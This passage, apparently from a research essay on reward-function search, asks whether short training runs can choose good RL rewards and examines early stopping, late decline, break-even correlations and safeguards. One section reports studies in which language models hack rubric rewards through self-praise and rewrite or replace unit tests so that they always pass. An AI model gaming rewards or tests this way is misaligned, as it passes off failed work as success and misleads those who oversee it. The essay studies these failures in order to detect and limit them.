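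The language model stopped 62.1% of the runs. Fang and colleagues estimate that this reduced GPU use by 40–60% compared with completing every run. They don't report finishing any stopped run under its original settings to see whether it would have beaten the record, so the number of wrong stops is unknown.

The closest test of this is a search on the music-theory questions without early stopping. It reached a test accuracy of 82.8%, compared with 82.2% for the full system, while its compute efficiency was only 0.29 times as high. Early stopping therefore did little visible harm to the final result. But each search was done only once, and a search can stop several training runs that would have done better and still end with a good result, as long as it finds another good one.

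The per-run results give a more direct reason for caution. On three of the four tasks, the best schedule includes at least one run that the language model had stopped. In the music-theory search, the model stopped a run whose best validation score was 67.2%, below its predecessor's 70.0%. The system later continued from the stopped run's checkpoint with a higher learning rate and other changes, and reached 83.0%. A network with an unpromising curve can therefore still be a good starting point, which a designer who deletes the checkpoints of rejected candidates would never discover. Stopping the run may still have been the right decision, since the score might never have recovered under the original settings.

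The tables list 36 stopped runs out of 58. Completing a random sample of the stopped runs would give a first estimate of how often the language model was wrong to stop a run, but a small sample would leave a lot of doubt. If ten completed runs all failed to beat the record, the true rate of wrong stops could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

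## Does a short test miss reward functions that fail late?

A short test can drop a reward function under which the agent learns slowly at first, or keep one under which task return rises and later falls because the agent has learned to collect more reward by doing the task worse. Judging candidates by task return should expose such exploits, but only if the agent finds them before the test ends.

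Suppose the task return under one candidate reward function rises linearly to 0.7 at 30% of a full run, then falls steadily to 0.3. Under a second candidate, it rises linearly to 0.6.

| Training, % of a full run | 12.5 | 30 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early peak | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Steady riser | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The reward function that peaks early wins every comparison up to about 74% of a full run. A designer who picks it at 30% and trains to the end loses 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Successive halving with cuts at 12.5%, 25% and 50% would keep it at all three cuts.

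The methods that protect slow starters don't help here, and some make the mistake worse. Just before the peak, a rule that extends the latest slope gives the first candidate a ceiling of 2.3 and the second a ceiling of 0.6. A forecasting formula that can only rise would predict a final score of at least 0.7 for the first candidate. A slow starter's slope suggests that its score will improve, but an exploit that the agent hasn't found yet doesn't affect the scores.

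### Larger agents and learned rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave early evidence that these failures can be abrupt. They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. In most tests they varied the size of the agent's network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine rewards, performance on the real objective fell as networks grew, and with four of those five, the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size.

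In one traffic task, the objective was a short average commute, but the flawed reward was for a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway with little disturbance. Larger ones stopped the car before it could merge, which kept the average speed high because the cars on the motorway never had to slow down, but the stopped car never completed its trip.

Pan and colleagues varied the length of training in only one test, on the Atari game. The agent was supposed to survive and move smoothly, but the reward gave too little weight to smoothness. Longer training first improved the real score and then lowered it. Neither of the game's two rewards was among the five that failed as networks grew, so a reward can look safe as networks grow and still fail with longer training.

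They also measured how closely the flawed reward and the real objective agreed, once before 1% of training was complete and again after training. The correlation was lower after training but mostly still high, even where agents were exploiting the reward. Checking in a short run that a candidate reward and the task return rise together therefore gives a designer little protection against later exploitation.

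Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall for rewards that are themselves learned. Developers often train a language model on the scores of a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Human ratings are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the people. It labelled pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model on a small reward model's scores and judged it by the large one's. The large model's score, which corresponds to task return, rose at first and later fell. It roughly followed

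R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence between the two), and α and β are constants fitted to the data.

This curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). At twice that distance, 61% of the peak gain remains. At 2.7 times the distance, the gain is zero, so the model is no better than before training. In these runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If a candidate reward followed the same formula and peaked at 37% of a full run, the full run would end with no gain.

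Better reward models have higher peaks, but the improvement is slow. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of preference comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and used each resulting reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The peak gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

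### When exploitation starts

More recent studies record when language models begin to exploit the reward during a training run. They use tasks where the experimenters can score the intended objective separately from the reward.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the exploits themselves. One language model graded the answers of another, and a second grader added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen shortcut, such as praise for itself. Wang and colleagues dated the onset to the step at which the bonus had clearly raised rewards and the shortcut had become common among high-scoring answers. Two of the eight combinations of data and shortcut never reached that point. The other six did:

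| Training data | Shortcut | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Final test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

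A test at step 60 would have found nothing wrong with any of these rewards, and a test at step 200 would have missed three of the six. The odds ratio compares how often good and poor answers used the shortcut during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means that poor answers used it more. Shortcuts with low ratios generally took longer to appear, probably because training on the real task worked against them at first.

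Self-praise was the last exploit to appear on both data sets and also the most harmful. Training without a bonus led to scores of 47.4 on the health test and 33.3 on the instruction test, while self-praise left the lowest scores, below even those of the untrained model (42.8 and 31.7). These results come from one run per combination on a single small model, so they only hint that a short test may catch the milder exploits and miss the worse ones.

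Chance also affects the timing. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which a model wrote code and could earn full reward by cheating on the tests. It defined onset as the first step at which the model cheated in at least half of its answers. A higher rate of cheating before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset. Repeated runs of the same training recipe varied so much that ranking eight recipes on five runs each, and again on five further runs each, gave two orders with a rank correlation of only 0.67. One short run of a candidate reward is therefore a poor guide to when a second run would go wrong.

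Sampling more answers per problem made the cheating start earlier, probably because the model was more likely to find it by chance. A designer who saves compute by sampling fewer answers in a short test may therefore miss an exploit, because the agent trains for fewer steps and explores less in each one.

Deng and colleagues offer a partial remedy with a simulator that learns from a few runs how each batch of answers changes the chances of honest and dishonest answers. Fitted to ten runs of a small model, it ranked the eight recipes for a larger model with a correlation of 0.85. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model. The recipes differed in learning rate, problem order and number of answers, but all used the same reward. Nobody has shown that the simulator can rank different reward functions, and each new one might need its own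 reference runs.

A short training run can also end between two periods of cheating. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two language models edit the tests that checked their code. For about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but still failed, because the new tests included checks that their own code couldn't pass. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. After that they began replacing the tests with print statements that always passed, and this soon became their main strategy. The pattern held across five seeds for both models. A designer who checked at step 20 would have seen an agent that had apparently stopped cheating.

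The starting model also matters. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and a test file they could alter, and rewarded them for passing the tests. Two of eight ordinary models learned to cheat, while the others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then gave the models that hadn't cheated preliminary training on 15,599 worked examples, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. Several then began cheating within 100 steps of training on the same reward, and one ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles.

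Some rewards still work at the end of the longest runs tested. *ViCo* (2026) trained a model for 2,000 steps, twice the usual length, to write code that reproduces charts. The reward and an independent grader's score rose together for most of the run, and the grader's score fell only from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500.

Pan and colleagues had mostly linked exploitation to larger networks. The newer studies show that the same model can train on the same reward for hundreds of steps before it starts to exploit it, and that the delay depends on the starting model, the sampling and chance. No single evaluation horizon is therefore safe for every reward. But most of these experiments used loopholes that the researchers had planted, so they show how late exploitation can start but provide little evidence of how often it undermines the reward function chosen by an ordinary search.

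### Keeping the best checkpoint

A designer could reply that late decline does no harm if the final run also stops early. Saving the policy at regular intervals and keeping the best one gives 0.7 with the early-peak reward and only 0.6 with the steady riser. In that case the short test led to the right choice, and the last 70% of the run was unnecessary. Cardenoso and Caarls make the similar point that if the goal is a good policy, the reward is only a means to it.

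Reward searches already score their results by peak performance. Ma and colleagues' Eureka trains five policies on each final reward, tests each policy at ten points during training, and averages their highest scores. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) also uses the highest success rate reached in a run. A reward that peaks at 0.7 and then collapses gets the same score as one that reaches 0.7 and stays there, so the published scores can't show how often the winning rewards decline late.

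The reply works well when the designer can measure task return throughout the final run. *Critical-State RL* (2026) illustrates this with a simple formula in which task return peaks at 0.565 after 10 steps and falls to 0.449 by step 60. With noisy scores, stopping by task return ended the run at about step 9 with a task return of 0.560. Stopping by the training reward ended it at about step 19 with 0.547, which is nearly as good because the reward in this example soon flattens out. The second rule fails if the reward keeps climbing. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a job whose benchmark score peaks at about 55% of training while its reward score keeps rising. A scheduler that followed the reward would give this job more compute just as its benchmark score started to fall.

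Regular tests of task return usually take little compute in a simulator. They can be slow and expensive on a real robot or with human raters, and a designer who tests rarely may miss the peak in task return. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) trained a generator to write data sets that bring out a chosen behaviour in another model. The training objective kept rising over 100 steps, but the measured effect peaked between steps 20 and 50 for seven of the eight behaviours. In one case the effect fell from 0.163 to 0.077 by the end.

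Each measurement in that study averaged only three data sets, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest score partly selected for luck. When the researchers drew 256 new data sets from each chosen checkpoint, the average effect was lower than first measured for all eight behaviours.

A designer who can't measure task return during the run needs another way to decide when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a stopping rule that relies on a limit on how far the training reward can differ from the true one. In its experiments the rule prevented late decline every time, but it stopped so early that it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Losses of that size would reduce the early peak of 0.7 to between 0.63 and 0.39, and the steady riser would have been the better choice over most of that range.

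### Reusing the reward

Keeping the best checkpoint protects only one policy from one run. Designers may also want to reuse the chosen reward for longer training, a larger network or a new task, and the early score is weak evidence of how it will behave there. With longer training, the main danger is that nobody checks whether performance has dropped. A designer who extends the run and keeps the last policy gets 0.3 or worse from the early-peak reward.

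The evidence on larger networks is mixed. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, bigger networks often exploited rewards that smaller ones had not. Those comparisons used trained agents, so some of the bigger networks may have passed through a good policy earlier, which regular checkpoints would have saved. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters on the same learned reward. Both reached their best score at about the same distance from their starting points, so the larger model did not begin to get worse any sooner by that measure. But it was only five times the size of the smaller one, and Pan and colleagues saw sudden changes across a much wider range of sizes.

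A reward function that passes a test on easy problems, where honest solutions often earn reward, may still lead to cheating on problems that the agent can rarely solve. When Wu and Tang replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, one of their two models kept solving problems honestly instead of returning to cheating. They also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, and both models returned to cheating sooner when the limit was lower.

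Reusing the policy is also risky, because a checkpoint saved at its peak may already contain a little of the behaviour that later causes the decline, and further training could amplify it. The models that learned to cheat in Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle also cheated on other coding tasks.

A designer who plans to reuse a reward can check for late decline by training on the winning reward for at least a full run and recording both the best and the last task return. The early-peak reward has a best return of 0.7 and a last return of 0.3, while both are 0.6 for the steady riser. The early-peak reward is better for producing one policy under close measurement, but the steady riser is safer to give to someone who will train on it without checking.

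## When do the savings outweigh the worse choice?

A short test can lead to a better reward function even if it often ranks candidates wrongly, because the saved compute lets the designer try more of them. With a budget of 16 full runs, a designer can train 16 candidates to the end or 64 for a quarter of a run each. The best of 64 is usually better than the best of 16, so a candidate picked from the 64 may beat the best of the 16 even if it isn't the best of the 64. ORSO's savings came largely from this effect.

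### A break-even correlation

A simple model gives a rough idea of how accurate the short test has to be. Suppose the candidates' short scores and final scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and the final scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ. A candidate whose short score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected final score of μ + ρσz. The highest of K short scores is on average m(K) standard deviations above the mean, where m(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's expected final score is therefore

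μ + ρ × σ × m(K)

For full runs, ρ is 1. Since m(16) is about 1.77 and m(64) about 2.34, the 64 short tests lead to a better choice on average if ρ is above 1.77/2.34, or about 0.75. Finishing the selected run takes another three-quarters of a run's compute. Reserving that compute leaves enough for 61 short tests and raises the break-even correlation to 0.76.

This is an illustrative calculation, since real scores are rarely normal. It does show how the requirement changes with the length of the test. For a budget of 16 full runs, ignoring the cost of finishing the winner, the figures are:

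| Length of test | Candidates | m(K) | Break-even ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 of a full run | 32 | 2.07 | 0.85 |
| 1/4 | 64 | 2.34 | 0.75 |
| 1/8 | 128 | 2.59 | 0.68 |
| 1/16 | 256 | 2.83 | 0.62 |
| 1/100 | 1,600 | 3.37 | 0.52 |

Each doubling of the number of candidates adds less than the one before, so even a test a hundred times shorter needs a correlation above 0.5. For quarter-length tests, the break-even correlation rises from 0.58 with a budget of 4 full runs to 0.83 with a budget of 64. Short tests are therefore most useful when compute is scarce, as Eggensperger and colleagues found when they compared optimisers.

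The same formula shows how many full runs would give an equally good choice at a given correlation ρ. At ρ = 0.85, choosing among 64 quarter-length runs is about as good as choosing among 27 full runs. At ρ = 0.63, it is only as good as choosing among nine, so the designer would have done better to use the same compute to train 16 candidates to the end.

### Correlations in practice

The break-even correlation is within the range that researchers have measured. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The candidates were combinations of the learning rate and a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. After about 30% of training, the rank correlation with the final order was 0.85, 0.90, 0.85,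 0.76 and 0.63 for the five models, from smallest to largest.

At 30% of a full run, the break-even correlation for a budget of 16 full runs is about 0.78, or a rank correlation of about 0.76. Short tests would therefore help for the three smallest models, make little difference for the fourth and do harm for the largest. On a second data set, where the models were scored only on chat benchmarks, the correlation was 0.85 for the smallest model and between 0.65 and 0.75 for the others. These figures are uncertain because each combination had only one training seed.

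Mahadik and colleagues also simulated searches with a budget of roughly 16 full runs, using four statistical models fitted to their results. ASHA, which stops weak candidates early, clearly beat random search under two of the four models. CQR, which finishes every run but uses past results to choose the next candidate, was more reliable and clearly beat random search under all four.

The evidence for short tests is stronger in supervised learning. Egelé, Guyon and colleagues (2023), in *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?*, trained 200 randomly chosen network configurations for one epoch, a single pass over the data. They then trained the best three for 100 epochs and kept the winner. This took 200 + 3 × 100 = 500 epochs and reached a similar final test error to training all 200 to the end, which took 20,000. Successive halving used about four times as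 many epochs as this method without doing noticeably better.

The method worked because good and bad configurations separated in the first epoch. Egelé and colleagues concluded that the field needed harder benchmarks, including some on which one epoch would fail. A larger follow-up, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (Egele, Mohr and colleagues, 2024), covered 17 data sets. On all but one, stopping every run after the same number of epochs offered a better range of trade-offs between compute and accuracy than successive halving or curve forecasting. One epoch was often enough, though on some data sets it led to a significantly worse final result.

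Part of this success came from rejecting hopeless candidates. On three of the data sets, about 80% of the networks did worse than a rule that always gives the same answer. Reward searches also produce many failures, and a short test can remove those too. But one epoch covers every training example, whereas an agent 1% of the way through training may never have reached a state that earns task reward.

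Short tests do worse when learning curves cross. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves for classifiers, compares successive halving on two groups of five learning algorithms, with the budget measured in training examples rather than length of training. Halving nearly always picked the best algorithm or the runner-up in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often and lost more accuracy in the group whose curves often crossed.

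The design of the short run can also affect how well it predicts the full run's results. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used small models to rank training data sets for larger ones. With very low learning rates, the rankings appeared early and stayed stable. An early checkpoint was also about as informative as later ones when the learning rate peaked sooner. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a designer shouldn't simply cut off a schedule meant for a full run.

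### When the best candidates are hard to tell apart

The overall correlation can be high even when the correlation among the best candidates is low. *FEAR* (Dey, Shah and Bubeck, 2021) ranked 1,000 image-classification networks by short training and by final accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations on three sets of images, and its last column gives the value that the normal model would predict for the top tenth. The short runs used for the first two columns of figures differed somewhat in length.

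| Images | All networks | Top 10% by final accuracy | Top 10%, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.16 | about 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.90 | 0.42 | about 0.6 |
| ImageNet16-120 | 0.96 | 0.56 | about 0.8 |

Some drop is unavoidable because the best networks differ less from one another than from the rest. The break-even formula already accounts for this, but the measured drops were larger. Networks that learn slowly but end well don't seem to be the reason, since Dey and colleagues found none. If the top candidates are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one also does little harm.

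The loss is much larger if the early leaders are mostly fast learners with low plateaus. Suppose 70% of candidates fail and always score 0.05, 25% are like the fast reward in the crossing-curves example, and 5% are like its slow starter. The fast rewards score 0.55 after a quarter of a full run and 0.60 after a full run, while the slow starters rise from 0.39 to 0.86 over the same period.

The correlation between short and final scores is 0.94, because both easily separate the failures from the rest. With that correlation, the break-even formula predicts a final score of 0.84 from 64 short tests and 0.72 from 16 full runs. But the short tests almost always pick a fast reward, and its final score is 0.60. The 16 full runs include at least one slow starter 56% of the time, so their expected final score is 0.74.

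Adding candidates doesn't help here. Among the candidates that learn at all, the short test ranks fast rewards above slow starters, which is the wrong order. It can only pick a slow starter if the set contains no fast reward, which happens about 8% of the time with four candidates and almost never with 64.

### Errors that carry over to later rounds

In a search like Eureka's, a wrong choice also influences the later rounds, though splitting the search into rounds at first seems to favour short tests. If the budget of 16 full runs covers four rounds, each round can have four full runs or 16 quarter-length ones. Since m(4) is 1.03, the break-even correlation per round falls from 0.75 to 0.58.

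But the correlation between short and final scores is likely to fall as the search goes on. Revisions of the same reward tend to resemble each other, so their final scores differ less, while the noise between runs stays the same. Suppose the short score equals the final score plus an error, caused by noise and differences in learning speed, whose standard deviation is 0.75 times that of the final scores. The correlation is then 1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8. If the spread of final scores halves and the error stays the same size, the correlation drops to 0.55, just below break-even.

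If an early round rejects a slow starter, a full run at the end can't recover it. The one-epoch results don't show how serious this problem is, because both studies drew their candidates at random. Egele and colleagues left out guided search partly because the method that proposes candidates may interact with early stopping in unexpected ways.

Research on Bayesian optimisation shows how much a misleading test can harm a guided search. This method fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to choose the next test. Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, searched for the maximum of a mathematical function with six inputs. Each accurate test used 1 unit of the search budget, and each less accurate test used 0.2.

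When the test that used less of the budget measured a distorted version of the real function, searching with both tests found good points faster than searching with the accurate test alone. When it measured an unrelated function, the combined search, averaged over 100 repetitions, never caught up with the accurate-only search. The combined search kept using much of its budget on the irrelevant test.

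### Limiting the harm

Mikkola and colleagues propose a safeguard called rMFBO. It keeps two statistical models, one that combines all the tests and one meant to follow the path of a search with accurate tests only. At each step, both models propose a test. The method accepts the combined model's proposal, which may be a low-cost test, only if two conditions hold:

1. The combined model can already predict, with an uncertainty of at most c₁, the accurate score at the point that the cautious model wants to test.
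2. The proposed test would provide at least c₂ units of information about the best possible score per unit of cost.

If either condition fails, rMFBO runs the accurate test that the cautious model proposed. If both hold, it runs the combined model's proposal instead and gives the cautious model a predicted score in place of the accurate test's result.

In the experiment with the unrelated function, rMFBO's safeguard kept the search close to the result from using only the accurate test. When the short test was useful, rMFBO kept much of the speed-up, although one version fell behind the unprotected method later in the search. The safeguard can therefore slow the search when the short test is good.

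Mikkola and colleagues also prove a "no harm" theorem, which limits how much worse rMFBO can do than the accurate-only search. The limit grows exponentially with the number of tests, so they call it useful only in the first rounds. For a reward with five weights and a budget of 16 full runs, the limit includes a factor of 5¹⁷, or about 760 billion. Like other methods based on such models, rMFBO suits a search over weights better than one over reward programs.

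A designer can get a simpler guarantee by splitting the budget. Suppose the designer uses eight of the 16 full runs on randomly chosen candidates, uses the rest of the compute to run short tests and finish training the winner, and then keeps the candidate with the best final score. Under the normal model, the expected result is at least μ + 1.42σ however bad the short test is, compared with μ + 1.77σ for 16 full runs. In the example with 5% slow starters, the split gives an expected score of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for short tests alone and 0.74 for full runs alone.

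Another safeguard gives each candidate extra time to catch up. In *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, Arza, Le Goff and Hart (2023) used this idea to stop policy test episodes early, saving up to 75% of the computation time. Roughly, their rule stops an episode when the policy's score is lower than the score the best policy so far had reached a fixed grace period earlier in its own episode. They assume that a policy scoring poorly early in an episode will usually score poorly at the end.

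Designers could use the same rule to compare training runs. In the crossing-curves example, the slow starter reaches any given score no more than 17% of a full run after the fast reward does. A grace period of that length would keep the slow starter from being stopped early, while a fast learner that plateaus at 0.40 would stop after about 27% of a full run. As with other such settings, the designer would have to guess the right grace period before seeing any slow starters.

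### Checking a short test

A designer who plans several searches can measure whether the short test is good enough. For a search with 64 quarter-length runs, which takes 16 full runs of compute, the check could work as follows:

1. Before looking at any scores, choose 20 candidates at random and train them to the end, recording their task return at regular intervals. This adds 20 × 0.75 = 15 full runs.
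2. Calculate the rank correlation between early and final scores at several horizons, and compare each with the break-even value. This needs no further training.
3. Count how many of the best final candidates would have survived the cut, and calculate the selection loss.
4. Retrain the best three candidates with three new seeds each, which adds nine full runs. Record the last score as well as the best one, since some rewards decline late.
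5. In later searches, skip the random sample but carry three random low scorers to the end each time. This adds 2.25 full runs per search.

The sample in step 1 has to be random. If the designer finishes training only the early leaders, they can't find slow starters, and the correlation among the leaders will differ from the correlation overall.

Twenty candidates still give only a rough estimate. A measured rank correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.96, so it barely exceeds the break-even value for a quarter-length test. Published checks can use even fewer candidates. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between a small model and a larger one, based on five configurations. Five configurations ranked at random would match or exceed that about one time in 24, and the 95% interval is about 0.1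 to 0.99. The paper also describes high learning rates that worked well on the small model but could make the larger one overfit.

*PriorBand* (2023) uses a fixed threshold instead, classifying a benchmark as highly correlated if the rank correlation is at least 0.8 after 10% of a full run. This is stricter than the break-even value at that length, which is about 0.66 for a budget of 16 full runs. The margin is useful when the estimate is uncertain, but no threshold on the overall correlation would have detected the problem in the example with 5% slow starters.

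Step 3 is meant to catch it. *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (2020) uses two measures of this kind, a top-k preservation rate like the one proposed for EvoNav and the true rank of the best candidate that survives the cut. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022) suggests that such measures may be more useful than rank correlation when the goal is to find the very best candidates. In a sample of 20, they depend on only a few candidates, so the designer should pool them over several searches.

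The low scorers in step 5 are also useful mainly when their results are combined over many searches. If 5% of the rejected candidates would have beaten the winner, three chosen at random include one of these only 14% of the time. After 15 searches the designer has finished training 45 rejected candidates, and the chance that at least one of them beat the winner of its search is 90%.

The check adds 15 full runs to the first search, and the new seeds add nine more, for a total of 40 instead of 16. A search that used only full runs would need the new seeds too, since the best of 16 single runs may also have been lucky. If ρ is 0.85, the short tests save about ten full runs per search, which makes up for the check's 15 runs after about two searches. For a single search, splitting the budget makes more sense than a check that uses almost as much compute as the search itself.

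The result of a check may also not carry over to new tasks. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the correlation after 30% of training was 0.90 for one model but 0.63 for another in the same family. A designer who changes the task, the learning algorithm or the size of the policy network therefore needs a new random sample.
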